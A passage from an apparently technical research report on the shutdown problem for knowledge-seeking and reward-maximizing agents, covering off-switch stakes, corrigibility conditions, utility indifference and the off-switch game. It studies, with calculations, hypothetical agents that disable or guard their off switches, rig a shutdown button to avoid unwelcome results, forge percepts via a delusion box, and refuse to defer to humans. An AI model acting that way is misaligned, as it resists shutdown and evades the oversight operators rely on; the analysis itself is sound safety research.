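$$\text{last: }\tfrac{15}{8}\,g+\tfrac1{16},\qquad \text{first: }1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{15}{16}\,g.$$

| Value of each harmless experiment | Switch last | Switch first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1.94 | 1.47 | Last |
| 0.1 bit | 0.25 | 1.05 | First |

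In the second row, the agent risks its existence at the first opportunity because it has little else to look forward to. Pressing at some point in between is never the best plan. If the switch works with probability $p$ and pressing it is worth $I$ bits, then moving it one place later, from position $j$ to $j+1$, changes the total by

$$\gamma^{\,j-1}\Big[g\big(1-(1-p)\gamma\big)-(1-\gamma)\,I\Big],$$

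where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The sign of the bracket doesn't depend on $j$, so if one delay is worthwhile, they all are. The agent leaves the switch until last if $g$ is above $I(1-\gamma)/(1-(1-p)\gamma)$.

The assumption about the death percept favors pressing. If death is a missing percept, as it would be for a real machine, $I$ is only 0.5 bits and the threshold is half as high.

| Discount factor | Threshold for $g$, informative death percept | Threshold for $g$, missing percept |
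|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 bits | 0.33 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.18 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.02 bits | 0.01 bits |

A patient agent therefore postpones the test as long as it has almost anything else to find out. But as Cohen and colleagues note, an agent whose initial beliefs have finite entropy has only a finite amount of information to gain. The value of its remaining experiments must eventually fall below any threshold in the table, and at that point a discounting agent presses the switch. An agent that doesn't discount and has an endless supply of ever smaller experiments has no best plan. It always gains by doing one more experiment first, but if it never presses the switch, it forgoes what it could have learned from the switch.

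The result changes if the agent can safely learn for certain whether the switch works by tracing the wiring. It then gains the same 1 bit as it would from pressing the switch, and survives to run its other experiments. With a discount factor of 0.5 and four other experiments worth 1 bit each, tracing the wiring first is worth 1.94 bits, compared with 1.47 for pressing the switch first. After tracing the wiring, the agent would learn nothing more from pressing the switch, so it has no reason to. But if the wiring is intact, the agent now knows that the switch can end its learning, so it has a reason to keep others from pressing it.

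## How much would it give up to stay on, compared with a reward agent?

Once an agent knows that its off switch works, it has a reason to guard the switch, but guarding takes time away from its goal. How much time it should spend depends on its stake, which is the value it expects to lose if it is shut down now. If shutdown is a missing percept, everything after it is worth 0 bits to an information-seeking agent, so the agent's stake is all the information it still expects to gain under its best plan.

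### A stake that shrinks with every answer

Suppose an agent considers eight environments equally likely and can ask yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining candidates. Each answer doubles the probability of each remaining environment, for a gain of $\log_2 2=1$ bit. Three answers identify the true environment, so the agent would lose 3 bits if shut down at the start, 2 after the first answer, 1 after the second, and none after the third, when it can predict every percept (own calculation).

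Clumsier questions don't change the starting figure. If the agent first asks "Is it environment 1?", it gains only 0.54 bits on average, but it can then expect another 2.46. As long as the percepts don't stop, the average gain equals the average drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, so

$$\text{stake}=H(w)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(w_{\text{final}})\big]\le H(w),$$

where $H(w)=-\sum_\nu w_\nu\log_2 w_\nu$ is the entropy of the present weights and $w_{\text{final}}$ stands for the weights at the end of the best plan. An agent can't lose more information than its present uncertainty contains. For eight equal weights, that is 3 bits.

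With noisy evidence, the stake may never reach 0, because more readings always add a little certainty. For example, suppose an agent gives two environments even odds and has a sensor that identifies the true one 90% of the time. Its stake is 1 bit at the start, 0.47 bits after one reading, 0.10 bits after two that agree and 0.015 bits after three that agree (own calculation). An agent that maximizes value would still prevent its shutdown for 0.015 bits if it gave up nothing by doing so.

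The stake can also rise. Leike points out that the information-seeking value can rise or fall by any amount in a single step. Suppose an agent gives one environment a weight of 0.999 and divides the remaining 0.001 equally among $2^{20}$ others, about a million. If it can eventually tell them all apart, its stake is 0.03 bits. If a percept then rules out the most likely environment, the others are all equally likely and the stake jumps to 20 bits (own calculation). Such a percept is improbable, and on average the stake falls by exactly what the agent learns. But operators who wait for the stake to shrink could find that the agent suddenly has far more to lose from being shut down.

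### A stake that stays where it is

A reward agent that expects 0.6 per step forever, with a discount factor of 0.9, has a stake of

$$0.6+0.6\cdot0.9+0.6\cdot0.9^2+\dots=\frac{0.6}{1-0.9}=6.$$

Value functions that divide by the sum of the discount factors, here 10, give 0.6 instead of 6. One step later the agent has collected 0.6, but its remaining future is just as long, so the stake is again 6. The table shows both agents' stakes over time, and also gives the knowledge-seeker's stake with the same discount factor (own calculation).

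| Steps taken | Candidates left | Knowledge-seeker, no discounting | Knowledge-seeker, discount factor 0.9 | Reward agent, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 bits | 2.71 bits | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 bits | 1.9 bits | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 6 |

Only the trends are comparable, because bits and rewards share no scale. Multiplying every reward by 100 would raise the reward agent's stake to 600 without changing any of its decisions, so the first row doesn't show that the reward agent cares twice as much about staying on.

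The trends do affect how readily each agent would guard its switch. Suppose the operators will decide once, after the agent's next step, whether to shut it down, and will do so with probability $q$. The agent can carry on as usual, or use the step to disable the switch and gain nothing in the meantime. Let $V$ be its present stake, $V'$ its stake after one more ordinary step, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Carrying on is worth $V-\gamma qV'$, and disabling the switch is worth $\gamma V$, since it only delays everything by a step. The agent disables the switch if

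$$q>\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{V}{V'}.$$

The threshold doesn't depend on the unit of value, so it allows a fair comparison between the two agents (own derivation). For the reward agent $V=V'$, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it disables the switch whenever the risk of shutdown is above 11%, however long it has been running. The knowledge-seeker disables it above 16% with three questions left and above 21% with two. With one question left it never disables the switch, because it will have its answer before the operators decide. Once it knows everything, disabling the switch and leaving it alone are both worth 0.

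The eight-environment world is tiny, though, and in a larger one the difference appears later. With a hundred questions left, the knowledge-seeker's threshold is 11%, the same as the reward agent's, and with ten left it is still only 12% (own calculation). A discounting agent gives so little weight to running out of questions in the distant future that for most of its life it behaves as if the supply were endless. Without discounting, information is worth as much later as now, so the knowledge-seeker would disable the switch at any risk above zero as long as it had at least two questions left.

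A reward agent's stake in staying on can also change. It rises when the agent discovers a better source of reward. Martin and colleagues' results imply that a designer can move it to 0 by shifting the rewards, but any change in the agent's prospects, however small, then moves it away from 0.

### How far the fading goes

The best general result on how expected information gain fades comes from work on a reward agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced Inq, which explores through "expeditions", plans of some fixed length that are expected to yield the most information. They proved that the expected gain from expeditions of every length goes to 0 with probability 1, so Inq explores less over time. The proof relies on the finite entropy of Inq's initial beliefs. A pure information-seeker has no other goal, so the same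 fading would shrink its stake in staying on toward 0 (own inference).

To get finite entropy, Cohen and colleagues had to change the prior. AIXI gives each environment the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and the entropy of these weights is infinite. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved this for weights $2^{-K(s)}$ on finite strings of bits $s$. The proof is by contradiction:

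1. Suppose the entropy is finite. Then the sum of $K(s)\,2^{-K(s)}$ over all strings is at most some number $d$.
2. Divide each term by $d$. The results sum to at most 1, and a computer can approximate them from below (for all but short strings, which don't affect the argument).
3. The weights $2^{-K(s)}$ are universal: for any other weights of this kind, some constant $c$ exists such that none of them is more than $c$ times as large as $2^{-K(s)}$.
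4. So $K(s)\,2^{-K(s)}/d\le c\,2^{-K(s)}$, which means that $K(s)\le cd$ for every string.
5. But only finitely many strings have descriptions that short, so this is impossible.

The result also holds for AIXI's environments (own inference). For every string, there is an environment that sends the string as its first percepts and zeros afterwards, and the environment's shortest program is at most a constant longer than the string's. Limiting the programs' running time would make the weights computable, but *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves that the entropy of the time-limited weights on strings is still infinite.

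Cohen and colleagues use weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ for some small positive $\varepsilon$. This gives each term of the entropy sum an extra factor of $2^{-\varepsilon K}$. The sum is finite because $K\cdot2^{-\varepsilon K}$ is bounded, and for $\varepsilon=0.1$ it never exceeds 5.4 (own calculation).

With infinite entropy, the agent's stake has no fixed ceiling at the start. The agent could identify any particular string-sending environment after finitely many yes-or-no answers, but the average number of answers, weighted by its beliefs, is infinite. Leike therefore warns that the information-seeking value may not converge over an infinite future unless the agent discounts or starts with finite entropy. An agent with an infinite stake would have trouble choosing between plans, because one that begins with a thousand wasted steps could be worth as much as one that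 doesn't.

Discounting limits the stake again. A percept with two possible values yields at most 1 bit on average, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the stake is at most 10 bits, whatever the prior. If there are finitely many possible percepts, the stake also still fades in the long run, because the agent's weights converge with probability 1 and later percepts change them less and less (own derivation). But nobody could say in advance how long the fading will take.

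For an entropy-seeking agent, the stake may not shrink over time. Because the agent counts noise as information, a fair coin gives it 1 bit per toss forever. If the world of eight environments also contains a coin, the agent's discounted stake is 10 bits at the start, after it has identified the environment, and a million tosses later. Its threshold for disabling the switch stays at 11%, like the reward agent's. An agent with the utility $1-\rho(h)$, which counts everything learned so far at every step, has more to lose from shutdown as it learns. In the same world without the coin, its stake rises from 8.26 to 8.75 and stays there (own calculation, with shutdown as a missing percept).

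The fading also depends on the agent's memory. Orseau says in the MIRI interview that robots may lose their memory, for example after a collision, and that an agent would generally find it hard to notice changes to its memory. If the agent had identified its environment and an accident then erased its history, the stake would return to 3 bits (own inference).

### Agents that the environment can rewrite

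Ring and Orseau address a related question by comparing mortal agents to see which ones come to care only about staying intact. Several of their informal arguments cover only special cases.

The delusion box represents any shortcut by which a machine might control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. An agent forges its percepts by sending the box a short program at every step. The program turns the output of the inner environment, the world behind the box, into the percept that the agent receives. Initially the program changes nothing.

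The reward agent uses the box if it expects more reward with it than without it. If it believes with probability $P$ that the box exists, using it is worth more than $P$ per step. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r+(1-P)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward without the box and the $(1-P)$ term comes from generously assuming a perfect reward if there is no box. For the agent that earns 0.6 per step, using the box is worth more once $P>1/(2-0.6)$, or about 71%. If the box works, the agent's stake then rises from 6 to 10 (own calculation).

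Two other agents in the comparison also use the box. A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its percepts meet some condition, and it can use the box to forge the shortest sequence that meets it. A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for every percept it predicts correctly, so it makes the box send an easily predictable sequence. The knowledge-seeker would gain little from forged percepts. At best, they would let it rule out every environment without a box, but they would hide the differences among the environments that have one. It can learn more by looking at the inner environment.

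To make the agents mortal, Ring and Orseau store each agent's code in the inner environment. An infinitely fast device outside that environment runs whatever code is stored there. Each action includes a description of the agent that should run next, and each percept includes the code that the environment actually left in place. The survival agent's utility is 1 when its original code is in place and 0 otherwise.

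Statement 6 is about a reward agent that knows the true environment. It holds under two conditions:

- The only code that can replace the agent's own is a "simpleton", which takes the same action at every step and makes the box report a reward of 0.
- Information about the true reward can also reach the agent through a separate part of the percept, so that forging the reward doesn't blind it.

The agent makes the box report 1 as long as its own code is running, and the box reports 0 if the simpleton is running. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is also when the survival agent scores 1. Both agents look equally far ahead, so they behave identically.

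Ring and Orseau conclude more generally that real reward-learners with a delusion box may behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They also consider it reasonable to assume that an agent still learning about its environment would end up the same. They give no separate argument for either claim, and the first depends heavily on the circumstances. The agent protects its code only because the simpleton would turn off the reward. If the replacement left the box at 1, the agent would lose nothing by being replaced (own observation).

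The companion paper by Orseau and Ring studies a bargain of this kind, in a model where the environment can read the agent's code but can't change it. Alignment Forum's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that can get an extremely high reward by modifying itself so that it can take only some default action from then on. An agent that maximizes utility accepts, because no other choice yields as much. For the agent with a stake of 6, a reward of 1 at every later step would be enough, since that is worth 10 (own calculation). Shutdown is harder to compensate for because it ends the percepts. The compensation would have to fit into a last reward of at most 1, so the agent would refuse.

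A drive to survive can also get in the way of learning. In the example behind Statement 5, one action is safe, and the other deletes the survival agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers it likely enough that the second action does this, it never tries that action again, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless or even useful.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a conflict, because forging their percepts stops them from seeing dangers coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first look for a safe state, which it could reach "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating". They call the prediction-seeker's position a "cruel dilemma" because it needs information about the world to live longer, but new information brings prediction errors. They conclude that both agents come to resemble survival agents.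 The goal-seeker can resemble one only until it reaches its goal. After that it has no more utility to gain, so its stake is 0 (own inference). Any goal that an agent can use up, not just gaining knowledge, makes its stake fade in this way.

Statement 7 is that the knowledge-seeker can't be reduced to a survival agent. The argument uses a simpler stand-in, an agent that scores 1 whenever a percept differs from its prediction, and assumes that an agent whose code has been replaced receives only predictable percepts. A survival agent scores just by being intact. Under this assumption, the stand-in must also be intact to score, but the world has to surprise it as well. (The paper attaches these two reasons to the wrong arrows of its equivalence, but its verbal reasoning is sound.)

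This shows that the two agents have different goals, but not that the knowledge-seeker would resist less. The threat of death still makes it more timid, and the world of eight environments gives an idea of how much (own calculation). Suppose it counts its utility of $-\rho(h)$ only ten steps ahead. If it stays intact, it will know the true environment by then and score $-\tfrac18$. If the simpleton replaces it now and learns nothing, the score stays at its present level. The difference is $\tfrac78$ at the start, $\tfrac38$ after one answer, $\tfrac18$ after two and 0 after three. So in their model as well, even with the older score, the agent has less to lose from being replaced as it learns more, because percepts continue after the rewriting and the score still reflects what the agent has learned.

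The agent has less reason to avoid replacement as fewer questions remain open. Suppose a risky instrument answers one question and then, half the time, triggers the replacement of the agent's code. With all three questions open, using it first gives an expected score of $-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\approx-0.31$, compared with $-0.125$ for asking the questions safely, so the agent avoids the instrument. With only one question open, both choices give $-0.125$, because the agent gets the answer before any replacement. The reward agent of Statement 6 is never indifferent in this way, because if replaced it would lose a reward of 1 at every later step.

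## Can it be made to accept shutdown?

A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to resist shutdown once it has learned everything it can, but its operators may need to switch it off long before then. Researchers have proposed several ways to make an agent accept shutdown, nearly all of them for agents that maximize a reward or another utility. Designers can try most of these on a knowledge-seeking agent too, but usually only by giving it a goal besides gaining information.

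### What corrigibility requires

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its standard form. Informally, they ask that an agent tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, that it not manipulate or deceive them, that it repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and that it preserve their control as it modifies itself or builds other systems. For an agent with a shutdown button they turn this into five conditions on a utility function $U$, which the designer builds from an ordinary goal $U_N$ and a shutdown goal $U_S$:

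1. $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press.
4. $U$ gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes $U_N$.

*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) lists five conditions a utility function should meet for an agent to accept shutdown, and reports that none was known to meet them all. An information-seeker with open questions fails the first two, because it has reason to keep running after the shutdown button is pressed and to prevent the press. One that has run out of questions has no reason to prevent or cause a press, but it still isn't corrigible (this report's observation, not the paper's). It also has no reason to shut down when asked,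 or to prefer a successor that obeys the button over one that ignores it.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a variant of corrigibility called "shutdown instructability" by the agent's behavior rather than its incentives. The agent must shut down whenever the human asks. It must also ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever they would expect to be worse off if the agent carried on. Finally, it must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down never leaves the human below a neutral level of utility on average. Without this last requirement, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

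An agent like this never harms the human on average. Wherever carrying on would be worse than shutdown, the human asks it to shut down and it complies. Everywhere else, the human does at least as well as they would after a shutdown. So on average they do at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down wouldn't harm them on average. The definition still permits some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. An indifferent agent could satisfy the definition, but only if it happened to break ties in the operators' favor (own inference).

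### How a preference becomes resistance

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about when an agent will tamper with its button. In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press. If $x$ is that probability, and the agent values staying on at $v_{\text{on}}$ and shutdown at $v_{\text{off}}$, an action is worth

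$$x\,v_{\text{off}}+(1-x)\,v_{\text{on}}=v_{\text{on}}-x\,(v_{\text{on}}-v_{\text{off}}).$$

If the agent prefers staying on, the bracket is positive and the best action is the one with the smallest $x$, so it tries to prevent the press. If it prefers shutdown, it tries to cause the press. The size of the preference doesn't change which action is best.

To simplify, this report's formula assumes that the agent maximizes expected value. Thornley's proof needs weaker assumptions. The agent must think one step ahead, and its preferences must be transitive and must not depend on what other options are available. It must want better chances of outcomes it prefers, and must not care how probability is divided among outcomes it considers equally good. It must also judge tampering only by its consequences.

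An information-seeker can violate the last condition. It may learn more from the same percept after one action than after another, so it isn't always indifferent between two lives that differ only in what it did to the button (own observation). A curious agent may therefore test a switch that it would otherwise guard. When it learns nothing from tampering, the theorem applies in full.

The Second Theorem is about how often an agent will have a preference between a short life and a long one. Thornley's running example is an agent that discovers facts, much like the knowledge-seeker. Suppose its life is either short or long, it discovers between 0 and 5 facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 3, it must prefer a short life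 with 4 facts to that long life, because the extra fact breaks the tie. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life, so the agent is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. An information-seeker that doesn't discount reaches this limit, because it is indifferent whenever both lives bring the same number of bits. It has a preference in the other 30 pairs (own calculation).

This argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it ranks any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Every agent that maximizes a single number, including AIXI and all the knowledge-seekers in this theory, has complete preferences.

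By the Third Theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control its shutdown button. Guarding the button uses time and resources, but a useful agent must be patient enough to give up something now for more later. Thornley shows that if the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, it will give up any number of facts below $101\gamma$, which means up to 50 at a factor of 0.5, 90 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99 (own calculation).

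Designers could make agents impatient. Thornley considers this promising, but the more impatient an agent is, the less useful it becomes. This trade-off is worse for a knowledge-seeker than for the agent in the example, because the 50 facts in the example are lost for good, whereas a knowledge-seeker that guards its switch usually only delays its discoveries (own observation).

### Would real agents go that far?

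The general belief that agents will resist shutdown rests on what Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the thesis that some subgoals, such as staying in operation, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has established the thesis in the strong form that arguments for catastrophe need. Even if survival would help an agent achieve many goals, the agent won't necessarily pursue it, let alone at any cost to humanity. Money would help most people with many of their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law.

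Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which counts the ways to assign rewards to an agent's possible states. Most assignments favor staying on, since shutdown is a single state and staying on leads to many. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same counting, most agents would hurry into Dreamland and stay there. If that seems absurd, then counting reward assignments is a poor guide to what a particular agent would do.

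Neither objection applies to a knowledge-seeker (own inference). It values only information, so it has no scruples to weigh against its curiosity. Its goal is part of its definition, so there is no need to count possible goals. If it knows that Dreamland contains only predictable sheep, it expects to gain 0 bits there, the same as from shutdown, and it avoids both while it has something to learn elsewhere. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt that real AI systems will resemble this agent, but not to doubt what the agent would do.

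In a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) answers Thornley's First Theorem by arguing that it describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request should change the agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that carrying on may end badly. An agent that cares about human wishes will also dislike ignoring the request. Similarly, a dog that prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it may still drop it when told to.

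Suppose a shutdown request convinces a knowledge-seeker that there is a 90% chance that its next experiment will destroy everything it could ever study. The agent may still carry on, because the warning lowers the value of doing so by up to nine tenths but not below 0, and shutdown is worth exactly 0 (own calculation). The warning might lead the agent to choose another experiment, but it can't make the agent prefer shutdown.

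### Charging for observations

The simplest remedy is to penalize the agent for gathering information. Suppose it expects to gain 1 bit from its next observation, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and its designer subtracts 0.3 from its score at every step (own calculation, without discounting). The last column shows how much the agent stands to lose if it is shut down.

| Observation | Expected gain | Gain minus cost | Stake beforehand |
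|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 bits | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 bits | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 bits | −0.175 | 0 |

The agent prefers to make two observations and then be shut down. It could still learn 0.375 bits after that, but the penalty for staying on outweighs the benefit.

Statisticians call this a stopping problem. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, in which an investigator decides after each observation whether to take another. Morris DeGroot later measured the value of an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty, and expected information gain is one such measure. The investigator has to compare the cost of continuing with all the information it could bring, not just the information from the next observation. If the next observation yields only 0.1 bits but makes possible another that yields 2, the two together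 are worth $2.1-0.6=1.5$ bits after subtracting their combined cost, so stopping would be a mistake (own calculation). In the table the gains shrink at every step, so looking one step ahead is enough.

Wald's investigator incurs no further penalty once the sampling stops. The agent in the table incurs a penalty of 0.3 per step for as long as it runs, which gives it a reason to find and press its off switch. The penalty works like a negative reward shift, and the agent fails the condition against causing its own shutdown. A designer can avoid this by penalizing only the observations that the agent chooses to make, not idling. The agent would then be indifferent to shutdown after two observations, as if it had nothing left to learn (own observation).

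Neither version helps at the beginning. The agent still has a stake of 0.9 before its first observation, and a penalty high enough to remove that stake would also stop it from making any observations. With a hundred questions worth 1 bit each, a penalty of 0.3 per question leaves an initial stake of 70. The penalty makes resistance end sooner, but only once good questions are scarce.

A penalty of 0.3 per step halves the stake in avoiding shutdown for a reward agent that earns 0.6 per step, from 6 to 3, but the stake then stays at 3. An entropy-seeker that can toss a coin also keeps a stake, because it nets 0.7 bits per toss forever (own calculations). With the penalty, information gain is no longer the agent's only goal, though the agent still ranks plans of equal length and equal penalty by information alone.

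### Paying for what shutdown takes away

A designer can make shutdown as attractive as staying on, rather than make staying on less attractive. Soares and colleagues first show that a fixed reward for shutdown doesn't work. If the reward is too low, the agent will give up some reward elsewhere to keep the shutdown button from being pressed. If it is too high, the agent will do the same to get the button pressed, and might even cause harm deliberately so that its programmers press it. The reward has to match what the agent would otherwise get, which changes with the agent's prospects.

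Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference adjusts the payment automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, an agent that takes action $a$ scores $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S+f(a)$ if somebody does, where

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a].$$

Adding $f(a)$ makes the expected score after a press equal to the expected score without one, $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]$. The agent's expected score therefore doesn't depend on the probability of a press, so the agent won't give up any expected score to change that probability.

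For an information-seeker, $U_N$ is the information it would gain. If shutdown itself scores 0, the designer adds the agent's stake to the score of a history that ends in shutdown. In the world of eight environments, the added amount would start at 3 bits and fall to 0 after three answers (own calculation). These bits only change the score, and the agent doesn't learn them. The method also needs a finite stake, which an agent that starts with AIXI's weights and doesn't discount may not have (own inference).

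The point at which the compensating reward is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that sets this reward to what the agent would expect to receive once it has reached the state with the button. The agent may still prefer a route on which nobody can press the button. The reward has to match what the agent would get if it avoided shutdown altogether.

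Even the correct version has a strange side effect. Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, their compensated agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that is sure nobody will press it. In that respect it resembles an agent with a normalized mixture, which can't expect its percepts to end. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call one aim of such methods "effective disbelief", meaning that the agent behaves as if a certain event could never happen. They write that these methods can work even when nobody fully understands what the agent's reward implies.

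This disbelief gives the agent a reason to "manage the news" by having the button pressed after bad outcomes. In their example, a coin is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent can also build an arm that presses the button after tails. Because the agent assumes the button won't be pressed, it concludes that the coin will land heads and values building the arm at 10.

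A compensated information-seeker would do this with its experiments (own calculation). Suppose it gives environment A a weight of 0.9 and environment B 0.1, and one test will reveal which is true. Result A yields 0.15 bits and result B yields 3.32, so the test is worth 0.47 bits on average. If the agent rigs the button to go off whenever the result is A, only B is compatible with no press, and the rigged test is worth 3.32 bits. The agent would therefore arrange to be shut down whenever it got the unsurprising result, A, which would happen nine times in ten.

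The other known fault concerns the systems an agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy construction machines. Because the agent is compensated for whatever it would lose after someone presses the button, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop when that happens. A curious agent that builds robots to gather data would have just as little reason to make sure their off switches work.

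Carey and Everitt describe an improvement by Jessica Taylor called causal indifference. The agent considers what would happen if someone set the button's state from outside, instead of what it should infer from seeing the button unpressed. In the example of the two environments, if the button is forced to stay unpressed, the test is worth 0.47 bits whether or not the agent has rigged it, so rigging gains nothing (own calculation). The method also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building disobedient subagents. But it gives the agent no reason to keep its operators properly informed, which they need to be to know when to press the button.

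Compensation works in much the same way for knowledge-seekers as for reward agents. Information gain is then not strictly a knowledge-seeker's only goal, because it also values the compensation, which teaches it nothing. But it still pursues information as single-mindedly as before while it runs.

### Deferring to a human

A different approach is to make the agent uncertain about what it should maximize. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot whose goal is to maximize a human's utility, though it doesn't know exactly what that utility is. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, so that the human can switch it off before it acts. Switching off is worth 0 and the action is worth $U_a$. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats $U_a$ as a random draw that the human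 knows and the robot doesn't.

Acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$ on average. A rational human allows the action only if $U_a$ isn't negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a,0)]$. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U_a],0)=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a,0)],\;\mathbb{E}[\max(-U_a,0)]\big\}.$$

If the human always chooses correctly, the robot's gain from waiting for the human's decision is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Suppose the action is worth 10 or −6 to the human with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5, because the human stops the bad action and allows the good one. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $5-8e$, and the robot still waits as long as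 $e$ is below 37.5% (own calculation).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain about $U_a$ will wait only for a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the human first signals their preferences. When the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, a robot that is less confident than the evidence warrants is less useful.

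All of this depends on the robot wanting what the human wants. A knowledge-seeker wants information, so $U_a$ becomes the information it would gain from acting. That is never negative, so $\max(-U_a,0)$ is always 0, and $\Delta=0$ (own derivation). Even a perfectly wise human who pressed the switch only for the agent's own good could never help it, because acting never causes a loss that shutdown could prevent. Real humans press off switches for their own reasons, so to the agent they are just a part of the environment that may get in the way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot has no reason to defer to a human whose choice is unrelated to the robot's utility, because waiting yields only a mixture of the outcomes of acting and shutdown.

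Learning the human's decision can still give the agent information in itself. Suppose acting would yield 2 bits, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the human allowing it. The human's decision is already settled and has no bearing on those 2 bits (own calculation).

| Plan | From the action | From the human's decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer; death brings no percept | 1.4 bits | 0.36 bits | 1.76 bits |
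| Defer; death brings a percept | 1.4 bits | 0.88 bits | 2.28 bits |
| Disable the switch and act without watching | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Disable the switch and watch the human | 2 bits | 0.88 bits | 2.88 bits |

An agent that defers gets its 2 bits only if the human agrees, which has probability 0.7, so their expected value is $0.7\cdot2=1.4$ bits. Learning the human's decision is worth $0.7\log_2(1/0.7)+0.3\log_2(1/0.3)=0.88$ bits on average. If the agent receives no percept after death, it never receives the answer "no", and only the first term of that sum remains, which is about 0.36 bits.

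With a death percept, the agent expects to learn more by deferring to the human than by acting without watching the human's response. It would wait for the human's verdict only out of curiosity, and would stop waiting once it could predict the verdict. With or without a death percept, its best plan is to disconnect the switch and see whether the human tries to use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a similar limit on their own result. If the robot can learn about the human's wishes from another source, it may disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide.

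A reward agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 has no reason to defer either, because it has nothing to lose from acting. If some of its rewards were negative, it would have a reason to defer to a human who pressed the switch exactly when future losses would outweigh future gains (own inference). No comparable change would give an information-seeker a reason to defer.

Making a knowledge-seeker uncertain about what humans want doesn't help make it accept shutdown. It would study their wishes as it studies everything else, without adopting them as its own goals. Soares and colleagues give a similar warning about an agent that maximizes people's internal satisfaction. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist when its programmers tried to stop it from drugging people. In the off-switch game, the agent has a reason to defer only if its goal is the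 human's utility instead of information. Even then, Carey and Everitt warn that the agent may ignore instructions if it starts with inaccurate beliefs or the human isn't rational enough.

### Shutdown as the goal, or no preference about length

Goldstein and Robinson go further and propose making shutdown an agent's only final goal. Its operators would prevent it from shutting down until it had done some useful work. For example, they could ask for a set of experiments and let the agent shut down once it had delivered the results. The agent would then seek information only as a means to shutdown, so it would no longer be a knowledge-seeking agent. It would be similar to the agent behind the tripwire proposal, a reward agent whose rewards are negative. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls that kind of agent fairly safe but not very useful, since it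 shuts itself down instead of working.

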